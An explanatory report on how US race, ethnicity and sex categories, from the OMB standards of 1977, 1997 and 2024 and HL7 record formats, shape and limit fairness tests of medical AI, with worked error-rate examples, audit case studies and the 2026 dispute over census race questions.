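# Demographic categories in fairness tests of medical AI: what race, ethnicity and gender standards leave out

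## How categories enter a fairness claim about medical AI

Hospitals and insurers use artificial intelligence to estimate who is ill, who is likely to become ill and who should get extra care. Some of these systems produce a number, such as a 12% risk of cancer. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. A fairness claim is a statement that such a system works equally well, or treats people alike, across named groups. The evidence for it is usually a bias test, which is any procedure or published benchmark that compares a system's results across groups or patient descriptions.

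Someone has to choose the groups before a bias test can run. In the United States, testers usually choose the federal categories for race, ethnicity and sex because patient records already contain them. There are good reasons to use them, since they are few, large and comparable across hospitals. But the result for each category is an average over everyone in it, and people in the same category can fare very differently.

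### Comparing error rates across groups of patients

One way to test a system is to run it on the records of real patients whose outcomes doctors already know, sort those patients into groups, and compare how often the system errs in each group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) call this disaggregated evaluation in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*.

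Several error measures are in use, including sensitivity and the false positive rate. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it whom the system flags. If a system screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, and flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, its sensitivity is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. Both rise when the threshold, the level of risk at which somebody acts, falls. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate aggressively above a 10% risk accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer.

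AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the system gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. On 894 women, 434 of them with malignant tumours, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, which means it ranked about 91 of every 100 such pairs correctly.

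AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages the share of flagged people who have the condition over all levels of sensitivity; for ADNEX it was 0.89. It can mislead when used to compare groups, because it depends on how common the condition is. Random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.02 in a group where 2% are ill and 0.20 in a group where 20% are, with an AUROC of 0.5 in both. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that, when disease rates differ enough between groups, picking the model with the highest AUPRC favours improvements in the group with more disease.

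A system is well calibrated when the risks it predicts match how often the illness occurs. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to be ill. A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but even women who almost certainly had cancer would appear to have a risk below 1%.

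A broad category, one of the few top-level groups in a standard, might contain 1,000 sick patients. Of these, 900 belong to one detailed group, and the system detects 90% of them, or 810 people. The other 100 belong to a smaller detailed group, and the system detects 50% of them, or 50 people. The category's sensitivity is therefore 86% (860 of 1,000). If the comparison category also scores 86%, the test shows no gap, although the system misses half the sick people in the smaller group. Even if the system missed everyone in that group, the category would still score 81%.

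When a published audit finds no disparity, readers can't tell why from the result alone. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audit methods on synthetic patient data, lists three explanations that all produce the same output: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. Averaging within a category can also produce this output, by hiding differences between the people in it.

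Unequal scores can also mislead. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently in groups whose patients differ. Suppose a system correctly sorts people into two bins, one with a 60% risk of illness and one with a 20% risk, and flags everyone in the 60% bin. In a group with 500 people in each bin, 400 people are ill and the system flags 300 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. In a group with 100 people in the high-risk bin and 900 in the low-risk one, 240 are ill and the system flags 60 of them, a sensitivity of 25%. The gap still matters to the 180 sick people the system missed in the second group, but the risk estimates are unbiased in both groups, so the remedy is a lower threshold or better diagnostic information. Pfohl and colleagues advise auditors to state why they think the groups differ, and to reweight the data so that the comparison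 is between similar patients.

A claim that a medical AI system "works equally well" across groups needs a measure, and the right one depends on what the system is for. For a sepsis alarm, Roy and colleagues would compare the rate of missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, because delayed treatment can kill.

### Changing one detail in a patient description

LLMs allow a cheaper test that needs no patients, called a counterfactual vignette. It repeats a patient description with only one personal characteristic changed, to see whether the model's answer changes. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) first gives the model a clinical case with no social information. It then adds exactly one phrase, for instance that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter, and keeps the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings the same.

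Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, test pain treatment by varying the patient's race and sex. In one case, a 38-year-old has had sudden flank pain for three hours, is vomiting and pacing the room, and has blood in the urine. The model takes the role of an emergency physician, rates the pain from 0 to 10 and chooses a painkiller. Each case has eight versions, identical except that the patient is a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Half of the experiment states race and sex in the text. The other half gives only a name, such as Todd Walsh or Lakisha Washington, because a model trained to be careful about race might show less bias when race is stated than when a name suggests it.

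LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical LLM agent ten times on each of 16 unchanged vignettes and found that its decision differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An auditor who swaps "Black" for "White" and sees 9% of the answers change could therefore mistake random variation for bias.

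A flip rate, the share of paired runs whose answers differ, can also hide a real disparity. Suppose a model recommends an opioid in 50% of runs with one patient description and 40% with another, which would be a serious disparity. One run of each description would give different answers 50% of the time, but two runs of the same description would also differ 50% or 48% of the time, depending on the description. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the general rule that an effect adds only its own square to the expected flip rate, so a shift of 0.1 in the chance of a decision adds 0.01. They conclude that auditors should test whether the flips go against one group more often than the other.

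Young and Matthews did measure the direction of differences. Across 24 configurations of 17 models and 1,386 comparisons with a White man, no difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points out of 10. When they corrected only within each model, six differences remained, and in all six a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioids. The evidence against a difference is strong for pain ratings but weaker for opioids. The smaller of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid offers, and in the larger one 9 of 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for other patients to be offered one more often.

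Bellibatlu and colleagues note that swapping a descriptor tests only whether the model reacts to a piece of text. Real patients who differ in race may also differ in how a doctor writes about them, what language they speak and how long they waited before coming in, and a vignette that holds everything else fixed removes those differences.

### Construct validity and the reach of a result

Construct validity is whether a measurement captures what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, and Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* with the example of a depression questionnaire. Depression cannot be measured directly, so the questionnaire is made up of questions about symptoms. It is a good measure only if it covers the right symptoms and its scores agree with other evidence, such as a psychiatrist's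 diagnosis. An evaluation of one widely used questionnaire found that it fully covered six of the nine official criteria for depression, partly covered two, and did not cover agitation.

Alaa and colleagues then ran a similar check on MedQA, a medical AI benchmark made up of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. Researchers often treat a high score on it as evidence of medical knowledge. The team matched each question to ten real patient records that turned on the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly and 28% of the real cases. Llama 3 got 54% and 48%, so it did worse than GPT-4 on the exam but better on the patient records. Even when GPT-4 had the exam question right, it was right on only 29% of the matching cases. Part of GPT-4's drop came from its declining to answer, and matching by drug or diagnosis is a rough way to find similar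 cases. Both models are also long out of date, but the problem with the exam format remains, and it affects bias tests built from exam questions too. Equal scores across groups on MedQA don't show that a model performs equally well for those groups on real cases. The concern also applies outside medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on LLM benchmarks, ends with a checklist for establishing construct validity.

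In a pilot by Young and Matthews, the vignettes included the patient's own pain rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two of the four models returned that number in every response, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of responses. The pilot showed almost no difference between races, but it could hardly have shown one, because the models were mostly copying the rating instead of judging the pain themselves. Young and Matthews then removed the rating from the vignettes.

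A fairness claim depends on measuring the group as well as the outcome, and either measurement can miss what it is meant to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of socio-economic status, a person's position by such things as income, education and work. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they often use income as a proxy, a recorded characteristic that stands in for an unrecorded one. Income is itself hard to measure. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system counted pay over a rolling month, so a person paid £1,000 a month, on 30 March and 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Race in a hospital record is a reasonable measure of how a patient identifies, but it becomes a proxy when a test uses it to stand for skin colour or poverty.

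*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes external validity as a matter of which people, tasks and settings a finding extends to. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that regulators require developers to state those limits and support them with evidence. A group comparison often covers fewer people than its category label suggests. In the six cases that Young and Matthews wrote themselves, the Asian patients were named Wei Zhang, Hiroshi Tanaka, Mei Chen and Yuki Tanaka. These names are Chinese or Japanese, so a null result for them does not show how the models would treat a patient with a Vietnamese, Filipino or Indian name. The 86% in the earlier arithmetic also applies only to a population with nine patients from the larger group for every one from the smaller. At a hospital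 where the two groups are equal in size, the same system's sensitivity for the category would be 70%.

### The 2019 audit of a care-management algorithm

Broad categories can still be useful. The best-known audit in the field, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019), used just two. It studied commercial software that US health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra nurses and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The data cover 2013 to 2015, so the results describe the software as it was then.

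The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White, all from one large academic hospital. Patients who gave Black as one of several identities were counted as Black. The team put patients of other races and Hispanic patients in a supplementary table. It acknowledged that this coding ruled out any study of overlapping identities. The coding also cannot show differences within either group.

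The software gave each patient a risk score. Those above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th went to their doctor for consideration. The team compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at equal scores. The team then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

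The software did not use race as an input. Its designers had trained it to predict next year's health care costs, assuming that people who need more care cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that may include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. A system that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are. This is a failure of construct validity, because the designers used cost to measure need.

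A standard fairness check that used the same two categories but was based only on cost would have passed the software. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the score was close to calibrated on cost for both groups. Splitting the categories more finely would not have helped much. The error was exposed by a second source of information, the diagnoses and laboratory results in the patients' records. Two categories were enough because the shortfall in spending ran across Black patients as a whole, and both groups were large enough to show it clearly.

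The team then trained three new predictors on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting an index that combined health and cost, instead of cost alone, cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

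## US federal categories for race, ethnicity and sex

The 2019 audit could compare Black and White patients because the hospital already had a race label for each of them. Hospitals across the United States record race in much the same way because of a federal rule, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, also called the OMB standard. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that coordinates federal statistics, issued it in 1977 and revised it in 1997 and 2024. The standard binds federal agencies, and separate rules govern what AI developers must test or disclose. But the codes in electronic health records follow the standard, so an auditor can usually compare only the groups it lists.

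### From four races to seven categories

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote the first version of the federal standards, *Race and Ethnic Standards for Federal Statistics and Administrative Reporting* (1977), for civil rights enforcement. New laws required agencies to monitor access to housing, education and employment, and the agencies needed comparable figures. The standards listed four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. Hispanic was an ethnicity, and a Hispanic person could be of any race. OMB cautioned that the classifications "should not be interpreted as being scientific or anthropological in nature".

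The categories were broad. "Asian or Pacific Islander" covered people with origins in places such as China, India, Japan, Korea, the Philippines and Samoa. "White" covered people with origins in Europe, North Africa or the Middle East. A person of mixed origins went into the single category that best matched how their community saw them. Agencies could collect more detail as long as it could be combined into these categories, and both revisions kept that condition. A hospital can therefore record Hmong patients separately and still report an Asian total comparable with everyone else's.

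By the early 1990s critics were complaining that immigration and intermarriage had left the categories out of date. OMB began a review in 1993 and announced the outcome in *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997). People could now choose more than one race, and agencies were to prefer a person's own answer to an observer's judgement. OMB also split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander". Its interagency committee had advised keeping Native Hawaiians in the same category as Asians, while about 7,000 people had sent preprinted postcards asking for them to be grouped with American Indians, as another indigenous people. For a bias test, the split meant that results for Samoan patients were no longer averaged with those for much larger Asian groups.

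The 1997 version of the federal categories worked badly for Hispanic people, who had to answer one question about Hispanic origin and another about race. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino (more than 23 million) either gave no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race". If hospital patients answer the same way, an auditor who sorts them by race alone will have no usable label for more than 40% of Hispanic patients.

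The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced the separate questions on race and ethnicity with one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" Respondents select all the answers that apply, and a single answer counts as complete. The seven broad categories are White, Black or African American, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, Hispanic or Latino and, for the first time, Middle Eastern or North African. The Census Bureau tested a combined question in 1.2 million homes in 2015 and found that it led far fewer Hispanic people to choose "Some Other Race".

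The 2024 version also made detailed groups the default. Under "Asian", for example, a form must offer Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese, plus space for another group such as Pakistani or Hmong. Health organisations had asked for this so they could measure differences in outcomes within the broad categories. OMB chose the six largest groups in each category because small samples are often the main obstacle to publishing results for a group. An agency can ask for an exemption if the burden or privacy risk outweighs the benefit.

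Some Afro-Latino people objected that a combined question would make them harder to count, because many would tick only "Hispanic or Latino". The evidence is mixed. The 2015 test found no significant difference in the size of the Afro-Latino population between the two formats. In later interviews, though, about half of the participants ticked only the Hispanic box on a combined question, although they had ticked both Hispanic and Black when they signed up. A patient who ticks only the Hispanic box at a hospital is missing from the Black group in any audit of the hospital's data. OMB made the problem a research priority.

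| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Preferably two: race, Hispanic origin | Two: race, Hispanic origin | One |
| Broad categories | 4 races, plus Hispanic or not | 5 races, plus Hispanic or Latino or not | 7, all treated equally |
| Person of mixed origins | One category, by how the community sees them | As many races as apply | As many categories as apply |
| Detailed groups | Optional | Optional | Required, unless OMB grants an exemption |
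| Person of Lebanese origin | White | White | Middle Eastern or North African |

### What the categories measure and what they omit

The 2024 text describes the categories as "socio-political constructs" and states that they do not define race biologically or genetically. They are meant to give agencies "a common language for uniformity and comparability". An audit therefore uses the category as OMB intended when it tests whether a system works worse for people who identify as Black, but not when it uses the category as a proxy for genes or skin colour.

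The standard has no field for skin colour, religion, citizenship, income, sexual orientation or sex. OMB defines "Black" and "White" by where a person's ancestors came from, not by skin colour. Some commenters asked OMB to replace the colour words with regional terms, but it declined, partly because new names would make figures harder to compare over time.

Most of the detailed groups are named after countries, but they don't record nationality. A Nigerian citizen who arrived last month and an American whose grandparents came from Nigeria can both tick "Nigerian". The first may have no insurance and no earlier US medical records, while the second may have a lifetime of records. That difference could matter a good deal for a system that predicts illness from past care.

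During the 2024 revision, members of the public proposed finer divisions, including separate South Asian and Southeast Asian categories, a Caribbean category, and a way to identify descendants of people enslaved in the United States. OMB adopted none of these. It found that civil rights groups disagreed about whether and how to ask about descent from enslaved people, and it called for more research. Some of the proposed groups can still be identified in the detailed data, where Haitian and Jamaican are answers under "Black or African American". A test that uses only the broad categories averages these groups with everyone else in the same category.

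There is a good argument for keeping the list short. In 1997 OMB's review committee wrote that the number of categories should stay at "a manageable size, determined by statistical concerns and data needs". Each further split leaves fewer sick patients in each group, and an auditor can compare a hospital's patients with census data only if both use the same categories.

### How the categories reach a patient's record

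Most US systems exchange health records in formats from Health Level Seven International (HL7), which writes technical standards for health data. HL7's *US Core Race Extension* specifies how a record holds race. A system must support at least one of OMB's race codes, may add more detailed codes, and must include a text description. The detailed codes come from a list of more than 900 entries maintained by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and HL7 has assigned each race on the list to one of the five races in OMB's 1997 standards. Ethnicity has a separate field, whose entries fall under two values, Hispanic or Latino and not Hispanic or Latino, according to the Kids First guide to the same format.

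A system can meet this specification and store nothing more specific than "Asian". HL7's ballot draft of the next version, version 10, still uses the five races. A hospital that switched to the 2024 question would have to convert "Middle Eastern or North African" to an older race code before filling in the standard field.

Labels are also sometimes missing. Besides the five races, HL7's *OMB Race Categories* (2022) includes "Unknown", "Asked but Unknown" and "Other Race", though HL7 discourages using "Other Race" for statistical analysis. Patients may decline to answer, and some arrive unconscious or in too much pain to be asked. Auditors who drop these patients can miscalculate a system's sensitivity. Suppose 1,000 sick patients would identify as Black, and 800 of them have a label. The system detects 720 of the 800, or 90%. The 200 without a label were sicker on arrival and have sparser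 records, and the system detects 120 of them, or 60%. Sensitivity is therefore 90% among labeled patients but 84% among all 1,000. Guessing the missing labels from names and addresses also introduces errors.

The same race code can mean different things at two hospitals. OMB prefers people to report their own race, but where that isn't possible it accepts an answer from someone who knows the person, a match with an existing record, or an observer's best judgement. One hospital may ask every patient at registration, while another copies the label from an insurer's file or has a clerk choose it. The record contains the label, such as "White" or "Black", but not how it was obtained unless somebody wrote that down.

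Several commenters told OMB that an observer's judgement of a person's race is useful in its own right because it captures how others see that person. Perceived race may be the more relevant measure when the concern is that a doctor's prejudice shaped the notes a model trained on, but the patient's own answer is better for concerns about family history or language.

A person's label can also change when the form changes. In the 2015 test, 90.8% of Armenian respondents chose White when the form had no Middle Eastern or North African option. When that option was added, 79.0% chose White and 12.6% chose the new category. Among Sudanese respondents, the share choosing Black was 98.4% without the option and 87.2% with it. Contreras (2026) reported in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the number of Americans with two or more races rose from 9 million in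 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, and that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to better question design, coding and processing. An auditor who compares a system's results before and after a hospital changes its form may therefore be comparing groups with different members.

Even when labels are complete and accurate, the auditor must decide how to count people who have more than one. Most civil rights reports count a person who is Black and Hispanic as Hispanic only. An "alone or in combination" table, one of the layouts that OMB recommends, counts the same person in both groups. A third layout puts everyone with more than one label into a single multiracial group. OMB wants agencies to publish it only alongside one of the others because it hides so much detail. A system's sensitivity for Black patients can differ between these tables even though its output for every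 patient is the same.

### A Lebanese American patient under two versions

At a hospital that uses the 1997 version, a man whose parents came from Lebanon answers that he is not Hispanic and, as the definitions direct, that he is White. His record may also contain a detailed code or the word "Lebanese" as text, but the hospital doesn't have to store either, and an audit by broad category would ignore them. At a hospital that uses the 2024 version, he ticks "Middle Eastern or North African" and then "Lebanese", and he may also tick "White".

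Suppose 1,000 patients with heart failure count as White at the first hospital, and 50 of them have Middle Eastern or North African origins. An AI system detects heart failure in 30 of those 50 (60%) and in 855 of the other 950 (90%). Sensitivity for White patients in the audit is therefore 88.5%. If sensitivity for Black patients is also 88.5%, the audit shows no gap.

An audit of the same patients and system under the 2024 version would report 90% for White patients and 60% for Middle Eastern or North African patients, a 30-point gap that already existed but did not show under the older categories. The White figure also rises by 1.5 points because the categories changed, which someone comparing this year's audit with last year's could mistake for an improvement in the system. The 60% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 50 people, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere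 from about 46% to 72%. Even the top of that range is well below 90%, so the auditor has good reason to investigate.

The 2024 standard has limits here too. The 50 patients might be Lebanese, Iranian, Egyptian and Iraqi, with different diets, languages and reasons for emigrating, and a hospital of this size could learn almost nothing about each group separately. If half of them also ticked "White", a table with a single multiracial group would combine those 25 with patients who are both Black and Asian or both Native Hawaiian and White, hiding them almost as much as the 1997 standard did.

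If developers pool the two hospitals' data, as they often do to get enough patients, "White" includes Lebanese patients from one hospital and mostly excludes them from the other. The safe way to combine the data is to convert everything to the older, coarser categories, which loses the detail from the second hospital.

### Sex, gender identity and sexual orientation

The OMB standard does not cover sex. Health records usually have a separate field for it with two main values, male and female. Auditors find this field useful because it divides patients into two large groups and is rarely blank. But it stands in for the sex on a birth certificate, the organs a person has, their hormone levels and how they describe themselves. These agree for most patients but may not for transgender and intersex patients. A transgender man whose record was changed to "male" may still have a cervix, and a system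 that picks patients for cervical screening by the sex field will skip him. Formulas that estimate kidney function from a blood test also use sex, largely because muscle mass affects the result, and hormone treatment changes muscle mass.

HL7 set up its Gender Harmony project to record these facts separately. Its model has distinct entries for gender identity, for the sex or gender that appears on other documents, and for the patient's name and pronouns. It also has a "sex parameter for clinical use", which a clinician sets for a particular purpose, such as choosing the normal range for a laboratory test. A record can then store the patient's identity separately from the value that a kidney formula needs.

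The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, covered surveys and medical research in *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022). They recommended asking first what sex a person was assigned at birth and then what their current gender is, with "transgender" and a write-in among the answers to the second question. Asking both identifies people whom the gender question alone would miss, such as a transgender man, who may answer "male" to it. The report also recommended a question on sexual orientation, which neither the sex field nor the OMB standard covers.

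KSL's *Questions about sexual orientation, gender identity planned on US Census survey* reported that Census Bureau officials expected to add questions on sexual orientation and gender identity to their largest survey by 2027. But on 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that defines sex as an immutable classification as male or female. It instructs agencies to offer only those two answers on forms that ask for sex and not to ask about gender identity. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) describes the result as a near-complete removal of gender identity from future federal data collection.

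*Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the first Trump administration blocked an earlier attempt to add sexual orientation to the same survey. The census has never asked about it directly, although in 2020 couples living together could describe themselves as same-sex or opposite-sex. A hospital can still ask its own patients about gender and orientation, but it lacks a good national figure to compare the answers with. If 2% of its patients identify as gay or bisexual, it can't easily tell whether that reflects the local population or patients' reluctance to tell registration staff.

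### Delays to the 2024 standard

In a 2024 notice, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave agencies until 28 September 2025 to submit plans for adopting the new standard and until 28 March 2029 to finish adopting it. In September 2025 OMB moved the deadline for plans to 28 March 2026 and the final deadline to 28 September 2029. In March 2026 it moved the deadline for plans again, to 28 March 2027, and changed nothing else. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), updated a few days later, still gives March 2029 as the final date, but OMB, which sets the deadline, gives 28 September 2029 in its bulletin.

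The 2024 standard is still in force, and some agencies have already changed their forms, but others have backed out. The most important of these is the Census Bureau, which runs the American Community Survey (ACS), a continuous survey that researchers use to describe the population between censuses. In December 2025 the bureau proposed putting the new question on the 2027 survey, as The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on Puerto Rico Community Survey and ACS Revisions* (2025) reported. In May 2026 it announced that it would use the 1997 version instead. Michigan Public reported that the bureau cited OMB's latest extension. The extension allowed the bureau to wait, but it does little to explain why the bureau dropped a change that it had tested for more than a decade and was ready to make.

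Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) describes the conservative case against the new standard. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russ Vought, who now directs OMB, argued in May 2026 that finer categories give the government more ways to sort citizens by race and to justify programmes that favour some groups. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's policy plan, raised the concern that the new data could be "skewed to bolster progressive political agendas". The Center's objection is to classifying people by race at all, so it also applies to the 1997 categories, and better survey evidence would not answer it. Project 2025's concern is about accuracy, and evidence from the 2015 test and its follow-up interviews with about 75,000 households supports the new question on that point.

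### The proposal to drop race from the 2030 census

On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau went further with a proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), that would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census. Every census since 1790 has recorded race in some form. The bureau makes the constitutional argument that the census exists to divide seats in Congress among the states, and that this count should be "colorblind" and free of distortion from "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". Contreras also reports two practical reasons, that a shorter form might persuade more people to respond and that the government could take some of the information from records it already holds.

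The proposal does not violate the OMB standard, which tells agencies how to collect race data but doesn't require them to collect it. It also would not end federal race statistics, since the ACS and other surveys could still include a race question. The dispute is over how good the substitutes would be.

Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional staff director for census oversight, told Axios that the ACS cannot fill the gap because it is a sample and the census provides the benchmark for all other samples (*Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions*). The Insights Association argued in *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) that the change would "hobble" the survey industry's work and create costs for the many businesses that depend on it. Civil rights groups object to the use of records because officials would decide people's race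 instead of the people themselves. OMB's text partly supports them, since it allows matching with existing records only where people cannot report for themselves. Contreras notes that the bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts by race without asking people their race.

The bureau extended the comment period from 13 October to 2 November and received 149,928 comments by the close, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a coalition of data and census groups. An outside analysis that Contreras cites found that 86% of the first 52,424 published comments opposed the proposal. Advocacy groups had urged their supporters to write in, so that figure is poor evidence of public opinion. The institutional responses are more informative. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) lists opposition from 153 Democrats in the House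 of Representatives and support from 45 Republicans, along with submissions from city and county associations, tribal nations and statisticians. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, asked the bureau to withdraw the rule entirely.

In early December 2026 the rule was still a proposal. The Census Bureau must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions by 1 April 2028. Lawsuits are likely if the rule goes ahead, and a new president taking office in 2029 could try to reverse it, although by then the bureau will be close to printing the forms.

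### Health rates and representative test data

A disease rate is the number of cases divided by the number of people. Hospitals and death certificates provide the case counts, and the census or estimates based on it provide the population counts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, heart disease killed about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 White Americans in 2023, but the death rate was 21% higher among Black Americans. Such comparisons also have to account for age, because White Americans are older on average and heart disease mostly kills older people. Statisticians therefore need population counts by race and age, which a small survey cannot supply for every county.

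Errors in the population count distort rates of illness and death. If 200 people die in a group of 100,000, the death rate is 200 per 100,000. If officials matching old records assign 10,000 of the group's members to another category, the rate appears to be 222, which is 11% higher, although nobody's health has changed. Mismatched categories also distort rates. If death certificates list Lebanese Americans as White and the population figures list them as Middle Eastern or North African, the death rate will be too low for the new category and too high for White people. The proposed rule would also leave most noncitizens without green cards out of the count used to divide seats in Congress. If health researchers' population totals left them out too, their illnesses and deaths would still be counted, and calculated rates would rise most where many of them live.

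Most bias tests of medical AI use only a hospital's own records. An auditor can calculate sensitivity, the false positive rate and calibration from those records and compare them between Black and White patients without census data. Auditors need population counts to check whether those patients resemble the people who will use the system. Suppose a developer tests a system on 20,000 patients, of whom 600 (3%) are Asian. If the census shows that the region is 9% Asian, a representative sample would have about 1,800 Asian patients, and the developer should find out why so many are missing.

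The same applies to a sensitivity averaged over a broad category, which fell from 86% to 70% in the earlier example when the mix of detailed groups changed. To know what sensitivity to expect in a particular city, a hospital needs the local size of each detailed group, which sample surveys measure least well.

These effects would be gradual, because the 2020 counts will remain the base for population estimates for some years. But the estimates would become less accurate the longer they went without a new count by race. Data users would have to rely more on the ACS, which may itself publish less detail. *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) describes new Commerce Department limits on noise infusion, a set of methods that protect privacy by slightly altering published figures. If the bureau can't alter a figure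 that might identify someone, it may have to withhold it, and the figures most likely to identify someone are those for small groups in small places.

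## Which patient characteristics medical AI tests cover and which the rules name

Unlike auditors who depend on hospital records, researchers who write their own questions for an LLM can put any characteristic in the patient description and so compare any groups they like. Most of these researchers have still tested only gender and race.

### The count up to July 2024

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, searched five databases for peer-reviewed studies of demographic bias in medical LLMs. They found 24, published between 2021 and July 2024. Sixteen examined gender and 11 race or ethnicity.

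Of the 24 studies in the review's list, 18 tested only gender, race or ethnicity. One looked at "sex", three covered class or socio-economic status (the review's text gives two), two covered age, and one each covered disability, religion, and culture and language. Sexual orientation does not appear in the list, although according to the text one study, by Yeh and colleagues, tested it.

Even these figures overstate how much medical testing there was. Omar and colleagues meant to include only studies of medical tasks, but judging by titles and descriptions, about half of the 24 are about something else, such as recommendation letters, advice to students, or the adjectives that Spanish language models attach to men and women. The remaining 12 or so cover subjects such as diagnosis, radiology reports and seizure outcomes. Eight of them tested race or ethnicity, seven tested gender or sex, and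 one tested socio-economic status. None tested religion or sexual orientation. The only religion study among the 24 measured prejudice in general-purpose language models, and the only orientation study seems to have done the same with GPT-3.5.

The review's other main figure, that 22 of the 24 studies found bias, is less reliable. Omar and colleagues report racial or ethnic bias in 10 of 11 studies, but they list two of those 11 as finding no significant bias and a third as finding none in diagnosis. They also warn that journals publish negative results less often. The count of characteristics is easier to check, and they too conclude from it that few studies addressed sexual orientation and almost none looked beyond cisgender men and women.

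### Newer benchmarks and studies

Two benchmarks appeared in 2024, at about the time the review's search ended. *DiversityMedQA* (Rawat and colleagues, 2024) changes the patient's gender or ethnicity in MedQA's exam questions. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) introduced *EquityMedQA*, seven sets of questions, many written to provoke a biased answer. Human raters judge the answers for problems such as stereotyping or accepting a false premise about a group. This can catch harms that changing the patient's details would miss, but it does not produce a score for each group.

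OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a common test for health chatbots, consists of 5,000 conversations and grading criteria written by 262 physicians. OpenAI reports scores by theme, such as emergency referrals or global health, and by aspect of response quality, such as accuracy, but not by patient group. A high score is therefore not evidence that a chatbot is fair across patient groups.

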